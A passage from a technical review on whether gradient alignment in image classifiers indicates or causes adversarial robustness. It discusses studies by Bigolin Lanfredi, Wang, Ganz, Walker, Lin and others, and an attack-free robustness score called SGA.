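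Poor estimates of Δx may also contribute. The penalty used the correct Δx only on the spheres and Squares, where it did at least about as well as PGD training. On the spheres, the penalised networks were more robust under every attack with a limited perturbation size. On Squares, PGD-trained networks withstood larger maximum-norm perturbations than penalised networks under PGD (0.501 against 0.435), but smaller ones under the Square Attack, which tries changes without using gradients (0.337 against 0.405). PGD had therefore overestimated the robustness of the PGD-trained networks. On the four datasets with estimated directions, PGD training did better under both kinds of attack. These datasets are also more complex, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the estimates.

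For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues also measured alignment with the direction towards each wrong class in turn, instead of only the nearest. The average alignment changed little, from 0.592 to 0.478 for the penalised MNIST networks and from 0.041 to 0.038 for the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks. The measurement therefore depends little on which wrong class is used. Much of the alignment may also come from what all these directions have in common, the removal of the object in the picture.

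### Correlations among PGD-trained networks

A fairer test of a measure keeps the training method constant. For each dataset, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues used PGD to train five networks at each of six or seven perturbation sizes, then calculated how strongly each of the two measures correlated with robustness under the maximum norm.

| Images | Correlation of Δx alignment with robustness | Correlation of cosine alignment with robustness |
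|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Squares | 0.883 | 0.870 |
| Digits 3 and 5 | 0.861 | 0.591 |
| MNIST | 0.897 | 0.185 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.280 | 0.656 |

This is the clearest evidence for a median-level link in networks trained without double backpropagation, the method Etmann and colleagues used. Δx does better than the image itself on MNIST, but the image does almost as well on CIFAR-10, the only set of natural photographs in the table. The networks differ mainly in one setting, the training perturbation size, so the very high CIFAR-10 correlations are open to the same doubt as the curves of Etmann and colleagues.

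The weak result for the image on MNIST may partly depend on the pixel scale. With values from −1 to 1, the black background makes up most of the image's norm, instead of contributing nothing as it would if black were 0. The cosine alignment with the image could therefore correlate differently after other preprocessing, while Δx would keep its direction.

The definition of Δx is less reliable for the X-rays, because the severity of the disease is continuous and most patients in the collection were near the diagnostic threshold. The nearest X-ray of the other class is almost identical to the original, so the direction of the difference is hard to estimate. The robustness measure is also weak here. The ordinary networks classified only about 66% of unperturbed X-rays correctly, so an attack lowers accuracy to 50% after changing the prediction for only the least robust quarter of the correctly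 classified X-rays.

For ImageNet, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues used six existing networks with different architectures and defences. Robustness had a correlation of 0.670 with Δx alignment and 0.426 with cosine alignment with the image. The one network that was not robust had almost no alignment of either kind. Without it, the published values, which are rounded to three decimals, give correlations of about 0.57 for Δx alignment and −0.93 for cosine alignment. Among the five robust networks, the more robust ones had slightly lower cosine alignment. Five networks are too few to establish a trend, but the positive correlation for cosine alignment came entirely from the difference between the non-robust network and the robust ones.

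### Comparing cosines with chance

A cosine alignment of 0.031, the value for PGD-trained networks on CIFAR-10, looks like no alignment at all. In a space with many dimensions, however, almost all directions are nearly at right angles to each other. The cosine between an image and a random direction in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, and its average absolute value is about

√(2/(πd)).

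For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, this chance level is 0.014. The alignment is about 2.2 times chance for the PGD-trained networks and 1.4 times chance for the penalised ones. For the ordinary networks it is 0.008, so their gradients are less aligned with the image than random directions would be. One possible reason is that these gradients change sharply from pixel to pixel, while neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so the products of gradient and pixel values cancel.

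For ImageNet pictures, which have 150,528 values, the chance level is 0.002. The five robust ImageNet networks had an average cosine alignment of 0.015, about seven times the chance level. This is half the alignment of the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks, but more than three times as high relative to chance. For MNIST digits of 28 by 28 pixels, the chance level is 0.028, and PGD training raised the cosine alignment only from 0.038 to 0.043.

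The Δx alignment has a different baseline because it keeps the sign, so random directions average to zero over many images. The values 0.041 and 0.031 for the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks are therefore not directly comparable, although Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues take the larger value to mean closer alignment.

A gradient can exceed the chance level without resembling the pictured object, because the formula assumes that all directions are equally likely, including very noisy ones. If a random direction and the image are both constant within blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, a CIFAR-10 image has only 192 independent values, and the chance level rises to 0.058, well above 0.031. Real photographs are not quite that smooth, but the calculation shows that smoother gradients alone could raise the cosine alignment as much as PGD training did. Comparing the gradients with random directions of the same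 smoothness would distinguish this effect from resemblance to the object.

### The normal of the decision boundary

Δx depends on the data and needs a generative network. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta instead use a direction that depends only on the classifier. This direction is the normal, the vector perpendicular to the decision boundary at the boundary's closest point to the image. In a linear classifier, the normal is the gradient. In a ReLU network, the gradient is perpendicular only to the boundary that the image's patch would have if it extended far enough, and the real boundary may lie at a different angle.

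Wang, Fredrikson and Datta prove in their first proposition that if the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, the gradients at x and at the nearest boundary point x′ differ by at most λ‖x − x′‖. They expect the gradients of robust networks to be closer to the normal, because these gradients tend to change slowly. The bound alone does not guarantee this, because robustness also increases the distance ‖x − x′‖. For a single-layer network, they show that averaging the output over noisy copies of the image brings the gradient closer to the normal, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to the noise level.

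Wang, Fredrikson and Datta tested the idea on ordinary and PGD-trained ResNet-50 networks, using 5,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and 1,500 from ImageNet. They searched for the nearest boundary point with several attacks, including PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, and kept the closest point they found. In their conference slides, they also give the angle between the two vectors as a cosine distance (1 minus the cosine).

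| Images | Network | Length of the difference between gradient and normal | Cosine between gradient and normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 59.9 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-trained | 1.23 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 8.48 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet | PGD-trained | 0.41 | 0.87 |

The cosines are better evidence than the length of the difference, because dividing all logits by ten would make the difference ten times shorter without changing any prediction. On ImageNet, the difference is about twenty times shorter in the robust network, but the angle falls only from 44 to 30 degrees. On CIFAR-10, the angle falls from 56 to 18 degrees.

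These cosines are far higher than any cosine with the image or with Δx on the same kinds of pictures, but like gradient agreement, they indicate how well the gradient keeps its direction, not the distance to the boundary. With more than two classes, the vector in these experiments is the gradient of the predicted logit rather than of the logit difference, so it is not exactly the normal.

The agreement between the gradient and the boundary's normal also does not explain why the saliency maps of robust networks look clearer. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta measured how much of each map lies inside a box that people had drawn around the object. The share was 47% for the ordinary ImageNet network and 60% for a robust one, whether the map used the gradient at the image or the gradient at the boundary, which gives the normal. Using the normal did not improve the ordinary network's maps by this measure,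 so the robust network's boundary itself must face in a direction that has more to do with the object.

Averaging the gradients along the straight line from the boundary point to the image, then multiplying the average by the difference between the image and the boundary point, did raise the shares, to 54% and 74%. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta conclude that one piece of the boundary is not enough to describe the decision and that a good explanation has to combine several nearby pieces.

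### Networks trained with a transport loss

The gradient, the boundary's normal and a direction towards the other class can also coincide by design. *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2022) studies 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output f(x) changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between images. If the sign of f(x) decides between two classes, |f(x)| is a guaranteed lower bound on the distance to the boundary, like the bound of Weng and colleagues with L = 1.

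The training loss is

average of f over class B − average of f over class A + λ · average of max(0, m − y·f(x)),

where y is 1 for class A and −1 for class B. The first two terms push the scores of the classes apart. The third penalises images whose score is on the wrong side of zero or closer to it than the margin m.

The first two terms come from optimal transport, the problem of pairing the images of one class with those of the other so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. If x in class A is paired with z in class B, the limit on f means that f(x) − f(z) is at most ‖x − z‖. When the loss consists only of the first two terms and reaches its minimum, the two are equal for every pair. The score then falls by exactly 1 per unit of distance along the straight line from x to z. Since it cannot fall faster in any direction, the negative gradient at x points along this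 line and has length 1.

Serrurier and colleagues prove that the gradient still points along the line between partners when the loss includes the third term, although the pairing may then be a different one. They also prove that the point

x − f(x)·∇f(x)

lies on the decision boundary if the two classes are at least some distance ε apart and the margin m is below 2ε. This point is exactly |f(x)| away from x, and no boundary point can be closer, so the lower bound is the true distance. A single step along the gradient is then the best possible attack. The score ‖x‖ − 1.15 for the concentric spheres is an example: it is 0.15 on the outer sphere and −0.15 on the inner one, and its gradient always points along the radius.

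An image's partner in this pairing is not always the nearest image of the other class. If two 3s have the same nearest 5, an even pairing must match one of them with a different 5. The gradient of an ideal network can therefore deviate from Δx. Alignment would also no longer measure robustness in such a network, because the cosine between the gradient and the direction to the partner is 1 at every image, whatever its distance to the boundary. The output f(x) gives that distance directly.

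The proofs apply to a perfect minimum of the loss, which training only approximates. On photographs, Serrurier and colleagues support the theory mainly with pictures and scores for explanation quality. In portraits, following the gradient past the boundary changed closed mouths into open ones. The results were less clear on ImageNet, possibly because its thousand classes would require a transport plan for every pair.

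One score measures whether the network's output falls when noise replaces the pixels that a saliency map marks as important. On ImageNet, plain gradient maps scored 0.240 for networks trained with the transport loss and 0.004 for ordinary networks. On cats and dogs, the difference was small, 0.091 against 0.080. The transport networks were also less accurate, with 96% against 98% on cats and dogs and 67% against 75% on ImageNet, and they took three to six times as long to train. A transport network with twice as many parameters reached 70% on ImageNet.

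Serrurier and colleagues also found that the ImageNet network's saliency maps matched the regions that people consider important better than the maps of more than 100 other networks did. Such agreement does not necessarily make a map useful. Fel (2024), a co-author of the study, reports in the thesis *Sparks of Explainability Recent Advancements in Explaining Large Vision Models* that maps of this general kind helped users find biases in simple cases but were ineffective in complex ones.

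## Whether training for aligned gradients makes a classifier robust

If alignment and robustness rise together, training a network for alignment might make it robust without training on attacked images. Etmann and colleagues proposed an alignment penalty in 2019, but warned that it would also shrink the gradient. Shrinking the gradient can make a network more robust whatever the gradient's direction, which is the idea behind double backpropagation. So if an alignment penalty increases robustness, the cause could be the gradient's direction or its size. The same uncertainty applies to the Δx penalty of Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues.

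### Size and direction

The linearised distance shows how closely size and direction are connected. Let the lead be the difference between the predicted and rival logits, and let g† be its gradient. Then

ρ̃(x) = lead / ‖g†‖,

which depends on the gradient's length but not on its direction. In a network without biases, the lead also equals the gradient's length times the alignment, so

‖g†‖ = lead / α†(x).

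In a classifier without biases, alignment is inversely proportional to the gradient's length when the lead is fixed. Training that doubles the alignment therefore halves the length, and a penalty on gradient size has the same effect on alignment if it halves the length.

In a classifier with biases, training can raise the alignment without increasing the linearised distance to the decision boundary. Suppose that the lead is 5, the gradient has length 10 and the offset is zero, so the alignment is 0.5. Training could turn the gradient towards the image until the alignment is 1. If the gradient keeps its length, the inner product of image and gradient rises to 10, and an offset of −5 keeps the lead at 5. The linearised distance, which is the lead divided by the gradient's length, is 0.5 both before and after, so turning the gradient does not improve Euclidean robustness to first order.

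Direction matters more under the maximum norm, where the linearised distance is the lead divided by the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, this sum is 388 times the gradient's Euclidean length if all entries are equally large, but only 123 times if a tenth of them are equally large and the rest are zero. Concentrating the gradient on fewer pixels could therefore triple the linearised distance without shortening the gradient. Direction could also matter beyond this linear approximation if the gradients of a network with aligned gradients change less around the image.

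An experiment that isolates direction would have to compare networks whose gradients are equally long relative to the lead.

### Why a size penalty produces alignment

Walker and colleagues point out that ordinary training does not directly penalize a gradient component at right angles to the image, because in a bias-free network that component does not affect the logits at that image. It matters only when the network receives a slightly different image. If a small random perturbation e keeps the image within the same linear patch, the logits change by Je, where J is the matrix whose rows are the logits' gradients. This change includes the contribution of the perpendicular components.

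Walker and colleagues therefore penalise the average squared change of the logits under random noise, divided by the noise variance. As the noise shrinks, this quantity approaches the sum of the squared entries of J, so penalising gradient size has the same effect. The penalty removes the gradient components that the classifier does not need at the training images, and the remaining gradient points along the image. For networks with biases, they treat the constant term as an extra pixel that always equals 1.

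They also tried penalising only the perpendicular part of J, which rewards alignment directly. On MNIST, with a fully connected network, penalising the whole of J was the most effective way to produce both alignment and robustness. The perpendicular penalty also penalises the size of part of the gradient, so even this comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of direction.

According to their theorem, an aligned gradient allows the largest linearised distance, ‖x‖ + λ, provided that the offset gap is at most λ for every wrong class. Without this limit, a constant classifier would have the largest distance because its gradient is zero. Reaching the maximum also requires an offset difference of λ in favour of the true class. The aligned classifier in their proof has an offset gap of 1/‖x‖, so it reaches the maximum only if λ = 1/‖x‖.

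Alignment alone does not make a classifier robust, as another construction in the same paper shows. To prove that a network can align perfectly with any training set, Walker and colleagues scale all images to length 1 and give the network one hidden unit per image. The unit's weights equal the image, and its bias is −(1 + s)/2, where s is the image's largest inner product with any other training image. Among the training images, only the unit's own image turns it on. If s is 0.9, the unit's output for that image is 0.05. Darkening the image by a distance of 0.05 turns the unit off, which leaves all logits tied at zero. The image is therefore only 0.05 from the decision boundary, even though its alignment is 1, the highest possible value.

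Walker and colleagues ran their main robustness experiment on tabular data, not images, and without the gradient penalty. They used recursive feature machines, which classify an example by its similarity to the training examples and learn which combinations of features count towards similarity. Starting this learning from the covariance of the data instead of an identity matrix raised the average cosine alignment from 0.31 to 0.38. The share of correctly classified test examples that PGD could flip fell from 71.6% to 68.3%, and accuracy on unperturbed examples fell from 84.9% to 83.2%.

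This effect is small and uneven. Across the datasets, the change in attack success averaged −3.26, with a standard deviation of 14.2. Walker and colleagues did not hold gradient size constant, and in this experiment they attacked only with PGD. The new starting matrix also changes which features matter from the start, so alignment may not have caused the change in attack success.

Besides robustness, alignment depends on data augmentation and model size. In networks trained on 2,000 MNIST digits, stronger augmentation (rotations, shifts and noise) reduced alignment. In robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks, larger models aligned more closely with the same training images. The theory predicts both effects because it assumes that a network can change its loss at one training image without affecting the others, which is easier with a large network and harder with many similar images.

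### Gradients that point towards other classes

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained image classifiers directly for the property that Tsipras and colleagues had noticed in robust networks, that following the gradient turns an image into a recognisable member of another class. Their training loss is

cross-entropy + λ · sum over classes j of [1 − cos(∇Ψⱼ(x), tⱼ(x))],

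where tⱼ(x) is a target direction for the gradient of logit j. The second term uses only the angle between the two vectors, and the classifier never trains on perturbed images.

Three of the four targets point from the image x to a representative of class j. The representative is an arbitrary training image of the class, the average of the class, or the image of the class nearest to x. The fourth target comes from a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise from images. Such a network estimates the gradient of the log probability of a noisy image, with or without knowledge of its class. By Bayes' rule,

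∇ log p(j | x) = ∇ log p(x | j) − ∇ log p(x),

so subtracting one estimate from the other gives the direction in which class j becomes more probable. Ganz and colleagues used a medium noise level. With too little noise the two estimates were almost identical, and with too much the result had little to do with the original image.

They tested the networks with AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack. The table shows accuracies for ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The Euclidean perturbation size is 0.5 and the maximum-norm size is 8/255.

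| Training | Unperturbed | Euclidean attack | Maximum-norm attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Target: one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Target: class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Target: nearest image | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Target: diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| PGD, Euclidean | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| PGD, maximum norm | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

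All four targets made the network much more robust but lowered its accuracy on unperturbed images by 12 to 15 percentage points. The attacks were strong and did not rely on gradients alone, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain most of the gain in robustness.

The networks trained towards the diffusion model also kept more of their accuracy at larger perturbations. At a Euclidean size of 1.0, their accuracy was 30.43%, compared with 18.81% for the network trained on Euclidean PGD attacks of size 0.5. The PGD-trained network therefore had more images with boundary distances above 0.5 but fewer with distances above 1.0.

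On other datasets and architectures, the results depended strongly on the target. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch, accuracy under the Euclidean attack was 61.02% with the diffusion target and only 14% to 15% with the other three, compared with 42.99% for Euclidean PGD training. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion target gave 65.96% and PGD training 46.04%. On CIFAR-100, the diffusion target had no advantage, with 29.25% against 30.51% for PGD training. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the diffusion target raised accuracy under the Euclidean attack from 2.37% to 25.21%, but accuracy under the maximum-norm attack was only 5.50%.

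Ganz and colleagues conclude that aligned gradients imply robustness. They argue that their method differs from a penalty on gradient length because it rewards only direction. But rewarding only direction can still change the length, since removing gradient components that do not point towards the target shortens the gradient unless the remaining component grows to compensate. The paper reports no gradient lengths, so the gain in robustness could come from shorter gradients.

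The results with simple targets also suggest that alignment with human perception is not essential. Using one arbitrary picture of a frog to represent the class for every image worked about as well as using the average of all frogs, and better than using the frog most similar to each image. If the gradient of each logit j equalled rⱼ − x, where rⱼ is a fixed representative of the class, the gradient of the difference between logits j and i would be rⱼ − rᵢ everywhere, so the network would classify images linearly. Training towards such targets may therefore increase robustness by making the network more linear. Training a network towards smooth but meaningless patterns, one per class, would help to test this, but Ganz and colleagues did not try it.

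The diffusion model may pass on robustness to the classifier even though it is not adversarially trained. Its gradients describe the best possible classification of noisy images, and a classifier that copes well with noise is already somewhat robust. Ganz and colleagues reject the method of Chan and colleagues as a test of their own hypothesis on similar grounds, because it copies gradients from an adversarially trained teacher.

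Alignment and robustness rose together as they increased λ. They judged alignment by eye, from images modified along the gradient, so this result doesn't give a numerical relation between the two. Adding the alignment term to adversarial training also improved robustness. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, accuracy rose from 43.54% to 45.78% under the maximum-norm attack and from 57.41% to 62.66% under the Euclidean attack. These networks had already trained on attacked images, so the term evidently added robustness beyond what that training provided.

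### Gradients that follow edges

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) tests a simpler target, a map of the image's edges, on the full ImageNet dataset. The map's value at each pixel is the sum of the squared horizontal and vertical rates of change in brightness. The training loss rewards a high cosine similarity between this map and the gradient of one logit, which is chosen at random, with more probable classes chosen more often. The network was a pretrained Swin transformer, attacked using AutoAttack with a maximum-norm perturbation size of 4/255.

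For comparison, the paper includes an ordinary network, a network trained with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient, and a PGD-trained network. The edge correlation in the table is the pixel-by-pixel correlation between the logarithm of edge strength and the logarithm of the loss gradient's absolute value.

| Training | Unperturbed accuracy | Robust accuracy | Edge correlation | Mean length of loss gradient |
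|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | −0.44 | 28.7 |
| Edge alignment | 76.80% | 35.02% | 0.39 | not reported |
| Gradient-size penalty | 77.78% | 51.58% | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| PGD | 77.20% | 56.16% | 0.57 | 0.31 |

Training gradients to align with image edges gave about 60% of the robust accuracy of leading adversarial training, without attacked images or a loss term for gradient size. The paper presents this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. Robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, so gradient masking is again an unlikely explanation. Gradient size could still explain the result, however, because the comparison of gradient lengths leaves out the edge-trained network.

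Although nothing in its training referred to edges, the network trained with the size penalty had gradients that followed edges as closely as those of the PGD-trained network. It was also far more robust than the edge-trained network. This would be expected if gradient size matters more than direction and alignment is largely a by-product, as in Walker and colleagues' account.

However, the size and direction of the gradient at the image do not fully explain robustness. The size-penalised and PGD-trained networks had the same average gradient size and edge correlation, but their robust accuracy differed by almost five percentage points. As the images moved in the direction of an attack, gradients grew faster in the size-penalised network than in the PGD-trained one. Training on attacked images therefore seems to keep gradients small farther from the image.

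A network could also satisfy the edge penalty without moving its decision boundary. Because the edge map is the same for every class, the network could add one function, with a gradient that follows the edges, to all its logits. As Srinivas and Fleuret showed, such an addition changes no prediction and therefore no boundary distance. The measurements suggest that the edge-trained network partly did this. Its logit gradients had a correlation of 0.61 with the edges, compared with 0.56 for the PGD-trained network. For the loss gradient, which depends only on differences between logits, the correlations were 0.39 for the edge-trained network and 0.57 for the PGD-trained network.

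Two other versions of the penalty failed. Training did not converge when the loss gradient itself had to match the edges. When the penalty used the saliency map, which contains the largest absolute gradient value at each pixel, training converged but the network did not become robust. Its gradient had the right magnitude along the edges but alternated rapidly between positive and negative values. Taking the absolute value removes these sign changes, so a saliency map can closely match the visible outlines of an image even though the network is easy to fool.

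*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* also found that the size penalty needs smooth activation functions. With the penalty, a ResNet-50 with ReLU units reached a robust accuracy of only 6.82%, and its accuracy on unperturbed images fell to 16.94%. Replacing ReLU with GELU, a similar function without the sharp bend, raised robust accuracy to 30.00%, close to the 32.64% from PGD training. Training with a gradient penalty requires computing how the gradient itself changes, and in a ReLU network the gradient jumps between patches. Alignment penalties require the same computation, so their success may also depend on the activation function.

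### Gradients that match each layer's features

*DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) also applies alignment inside the network. Each layer outputs a set of numbers called features. DeepDefense adds a term to the loss that rewards a high cosine between these features and the gradient of the loss with respect to them, with a separate weight for each layer. In the experiments, the term covered the first three layers of a convolutional network for CIFAR-10.

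The argument for the method is that if the loss gradient is parallel to the image, a perturbation at right angles to the image does not change the loss to first order. Lin and colleagues regard the remaining direction, along the image, as naturally safe because moving along it mainly strengthens or weakens existing features. In their experiments, pixel values run from −1 to 1, so moving an image towards the origin fades it to grey.

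The first part of the argument is correct, but it does not limit the size of the gradient. An attacker who follows a parallel gradient still raises the loss by about the perturbation's length times the gradient's length. Whether a slight loss of contrast can change the prediction depends on the lead and the offset. The boundary can lie very close to the image in this direction, as it does in Walker and colleagues' perfectly aligned network.

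Lin and colleagues compared six training strategies, with five runs each, on test images that all the networks classified correctly without perturbation. In the table, APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, and targeted APGD perturbs images toward particular wrong classes.

| Attack | Ordinary | PGD-trained | DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step (FGSM) | 27.42% | 53.17% | 77.86% |
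| PGD | 8.28% | 24.62% | 74.57% |
| APGD | 0.12% | 42.52% | 57.82% |
| Targeted APGD | 0.00% | 28.04% | 19.35% |
| Square (gradient-free) | 8.13% | 27.90% | 57.25% |

DeepDefense did much better than PGD training under most attacks, but worse under targeted APGD. Its accuracy fell from 57.82% to 19.35% when the attack became targeted, which suggests that the loss gradient had been a poor guide to the decision boundary. This is a sign of gradient masking, although DeepDefense also did well under the Square Attack. The failure of the other attacks does not prove that the boundary is far away.

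The choice of loss may contribute to the problem. Lin and colleagues trained with squared error, which adds up the errors of all ten outputs. The gradient of this sum can be parallel to the features even when the gradient of the difference between two outputs points in a different direction. That difference determines where the boundary between the two classes lies, and targeted attacks follow its gradient more closely.

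Lin and colleagues also report that attacks such as DeepFool needed perturbations 20 to 30 times larger to fool networks trained with DeepDefense. DeepFool follows gradients, so the larger perturbations do not prove that the boundary moved. All the networks were similarly vulnerable to an attack that changes a single pixel, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based training probably gives little protection against unstructured, gradient-free attacks.

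Their AutoAttack results cannot show whether this training makes a classifier robust. The results are about 86% for both DeepDefense and the ordinary network, but the ordinary network kept only 0.12% of its accuracy under APGD alone, which is one of the attacks in AutoAttack. The table also omits the perturbation sizes, so comparisons between its rows are uncertain.

Alignment also generalised poorly. In the first layer, the cosine was about 0.94 on training images but only 0.54 on test images. The paper does not report gradient sizes, so the improvement under the Square Attack could come from a smaller gradient, as with the other penalties.

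### Robustness off the data manifold

These experiments don't explain why robust networks have gradients that look like parts of images. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) argue that such perceptually aligned gradients arise when a network is more robust to changes that move an image off the data manifold than to changes along it. The data manifold is the thin surface that real images are assumed to form.

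The gradient of a score at an image has a part along the surface of plausible images and a part perpendicular to it. When small random noise with variance σ² in each direction off the surface is added to the image, the mean squared change in the score is σ² times the squared length of the perpendicular part. The same holds for noise along the surface and the parallel part. If a network reacts much less to changes off the surface than to changes along it, its gradient therefore lies mostly along the surface. Such a gradient points from one plausible image towards another, which is why people can recognise something in it.

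In a synthetic experiment, Ganz and colleagues placed 6,000 two-dimensional points on a straight line, in six clusters that alternated between two classes. Ordinary training and training that aligned gradients towards the nearest point of each class both gave perfect accuracy. Under a PGD attack with a Euclidean size of 15, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to zero, while the aligned network kept 75.5%. Neighbouring clusters were about 45 apart, so a boundary crossing the line at right angles midway between them would have been about 22 from each centre. The ordinary network's boundary instead ran close to the line of points, so an attack could reach it by moving points off the line.

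Walker and colleagues describe a similar mechanism, but use the direction of the image instead of the surface. In both accounts, ordinary training leaves part of the gradient unconstrained because the training images give no information about it, and robust training removes that part.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju also consider the ideal classifier, which outputs the true probability of each class given the image. They show that it is robust to changes that move an image off the manifold, because these carry no information about the class. It still has to react to changes along the manifold, since some of them turn one class into another. They measured perceptual alignment by comparing a classifier's gradients with those of generative models. In networks trained with a gradient-size penalty, randomised smoothing or PGD, this alignment correlated well with off-manifold robustness.

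They distinguish three regimes of robustness. Weakly robust networks, which include ordinary ones, are accurate, but their gradients do not resemble those of the ideal classifier. Networks with Bayes-aligned robustness resist changes off the manifold, remain accurate and have gradients close to the ideal ones. Excessively robust networks also resist changes along the manifold that should affect their predictions, so they lose accuracy and their gradients become less aligned.

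Invented numbers show how the direction can worsen while the gradient keeps shrinking:

| Regime | Gradient along the surface | Gradient off the surface | Total length | Cosine with the surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 3 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Bayes-aligned | 1 | 0.3 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Excessive | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

On this account, perceptual alignment rises with robustness up to a peak, where the network ignores only the changes that do not matter for the class. Training for ever smaller gradients eventually goes past this peak. In an MNIST experiment by Walker and colleagues, a very strong penalty on gradient size drove the gradients to zero and severely reduced accuracy.

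The theorem that full alignment with the image gives maximal robustness does not rule this out, because it applies to one image at a time and treats the network as linear. Suppose two images of different classes both have length 10 and are 6 apart. With zero offsets, the theorem allows a linearised distance of 10 at each. But if both are correctly classified, the boundary must cross the line between them, so their true distances to the boundary cannot add up to more than 6. An accurate classifier needs gradients that reflect the differences between nearby classes, and such gradients need not point along the image.

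Whether the account holds depends on the shape of the data. It fails on the concentric spheres that Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues used, where each class lies on its own surface. It fits better if real images of different classes lie on one connected surface, which is plausible for photographs but hard to verify.

The three regimes also concern similarity to the gradients of a generative model, not α(x). They still suggest another possible reason, besides the growing offset, why median alignment levelled off in the MNIST series of Etmann and colleagues. The most robust of those networks may have become insensitive to differences between digits. If so, their accuracy should have fallen at about the same point, but Etmann and colleagues did not report accuracy.

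## Alignment as a robustness score that needs no attack

Robust networks tend to have gradients that align with the image, so we might be able to estimate a network's robustness from its gradients without running an attack. This would save a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues report that AutoAttack took about 5.4 hours to test one large Swin transformer on 1,000 images. On the same type of GPU, their gradient-based score took about 18 seconds for 14 networks, using ten images each. Attacks also need labelled test images, which an outside auditor may not have, and their results depend on the norm, the perturbation size and the attack's settings.

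An alignment score that correctly ranks networks differing in only one training setting may still fail to rank networks with different architectures and training methods, because the link between median alignment and median robustness has to hold across all of them. Using the score to flag fragile images within one network instead requires alignment and robustness to be linked image by image.

Liu and JaJa (2018) proposed an early score of this kind in *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a network on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and then used it to classify gradient maps, which are the loss gradients of another model displayed as images. It correctly classified 28.7% of the test maps from a PGD-trained model and 31.6% of those from their own model, which was also more robust. Guessing would give 10%. However, this is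 a single comparison between two models. The loss gradient also depends on the true label, so a map may contain information about the class that does not come from the picture.

### Comparing the edges of the image and the gradient

Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), the score that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2026, compares the places where an image has edges with the places where its gradient has edges. For one network and one image, called a probe, it works as follows:

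1. The network classifies the probe, and one backward pass gives the gradient of the loss for the predicted class. If the probe has a label, the true class replaces the prediction.
2. A retention rule keeps all gradient entries, only the largest p percent, or only those above a fixed threshold. Each entry that remains becomes white if it is positive and black if it is negative, and all others become grey. Merging the colour channels gives a single greyscale picture.
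3. The same smoothing, if any, is applied to this picture and to a greyscale copy of the probe.
4. At each pixel, edge strength is √(a² + b²), where a is the difference between the right and left neighbours and b the difference between the lower and upper ones. Pixels above a chosen percentile of the nonzero strengths form the edge map.
5. A similarity measure compares the two edge maps. The network's score is the average over all probes.

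One similarity measure is the Dice coefficient, 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|), where A and B are the sets of edge pixels in the two maps. If each map has 1,000 edge pixels and 300 of them coincide, the coefficient is 0.3. The alternatives are SSIM, a standard measure of local similarity between images, and the average of Dice and SSIM.

Unlike α(x), SGA does not depend on which intensity is coded as zero, because adding a constant to every pixel value does not move the edges.

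However, no formula connects SGA to boundary distance. SGA does not use the numerator of ρ̃(x), which is the predicted logit's lead over the rival logit. Under two of its three retention rules, it does not depend on the gradient's length either. Wang and colleagues describe a general theoretical connection to robustness as an open challenge.

### How the settings are chosen

SGA has 16 retention rules, 12 smoothing options, 8 edge percentiles and 3 similarity measures, which makes 4,608 possible settings. Wang and colleagues tested four ways of choosing among them.

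As in their test of the linearised distance, they measured pairwise agreement, the share of network pairs that SGA put in the same order as a 50-step PGD attack. They do not report rank correlations, but without ties Kendall's rank correlation τ is twice the agreement minus 1, so an agreement of 83.7% corresponds to a τ of about 0.67. The averages below cover four groups of networks and, in batches of ten, unlabelled photographs from two collections, one of faces and one of places.

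| Protocol | Basis for choosing the settings | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Known robustness order of a different group of networks | 83.5% |
| Uncalibrated | Spread of the scores among the networks being ranked | 83.7% |
| Calibrated | Known robustness order of all but one network in the group | 85.4% |
| Oracle | Known robustness order of the whole group | 97.8% |

The uncalibrated protocol tunes the settings on the networks being ranked, without using any information about their robustness. For each batch of photographs, it picks the settings under which the networks' scores differ most, so adding a network can change the scores of all the others.

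The calibrated protocol needs a lot of information for a small gain. In the group of 14 networks, it uses the known ranking of 13 to place the remaining one. This could help a laboratory that has already attacked many networks and wants a quick estimate for a new one, but not an auditor who has no attack results.

The oracle result is weak evidence of how well SGA would work in practice, because five networks have only 120 possible orders and the oracle chooses among 4,608 settings after seeing the correct order. Wang and colleagues present it as an upper limit, not as a usable method.

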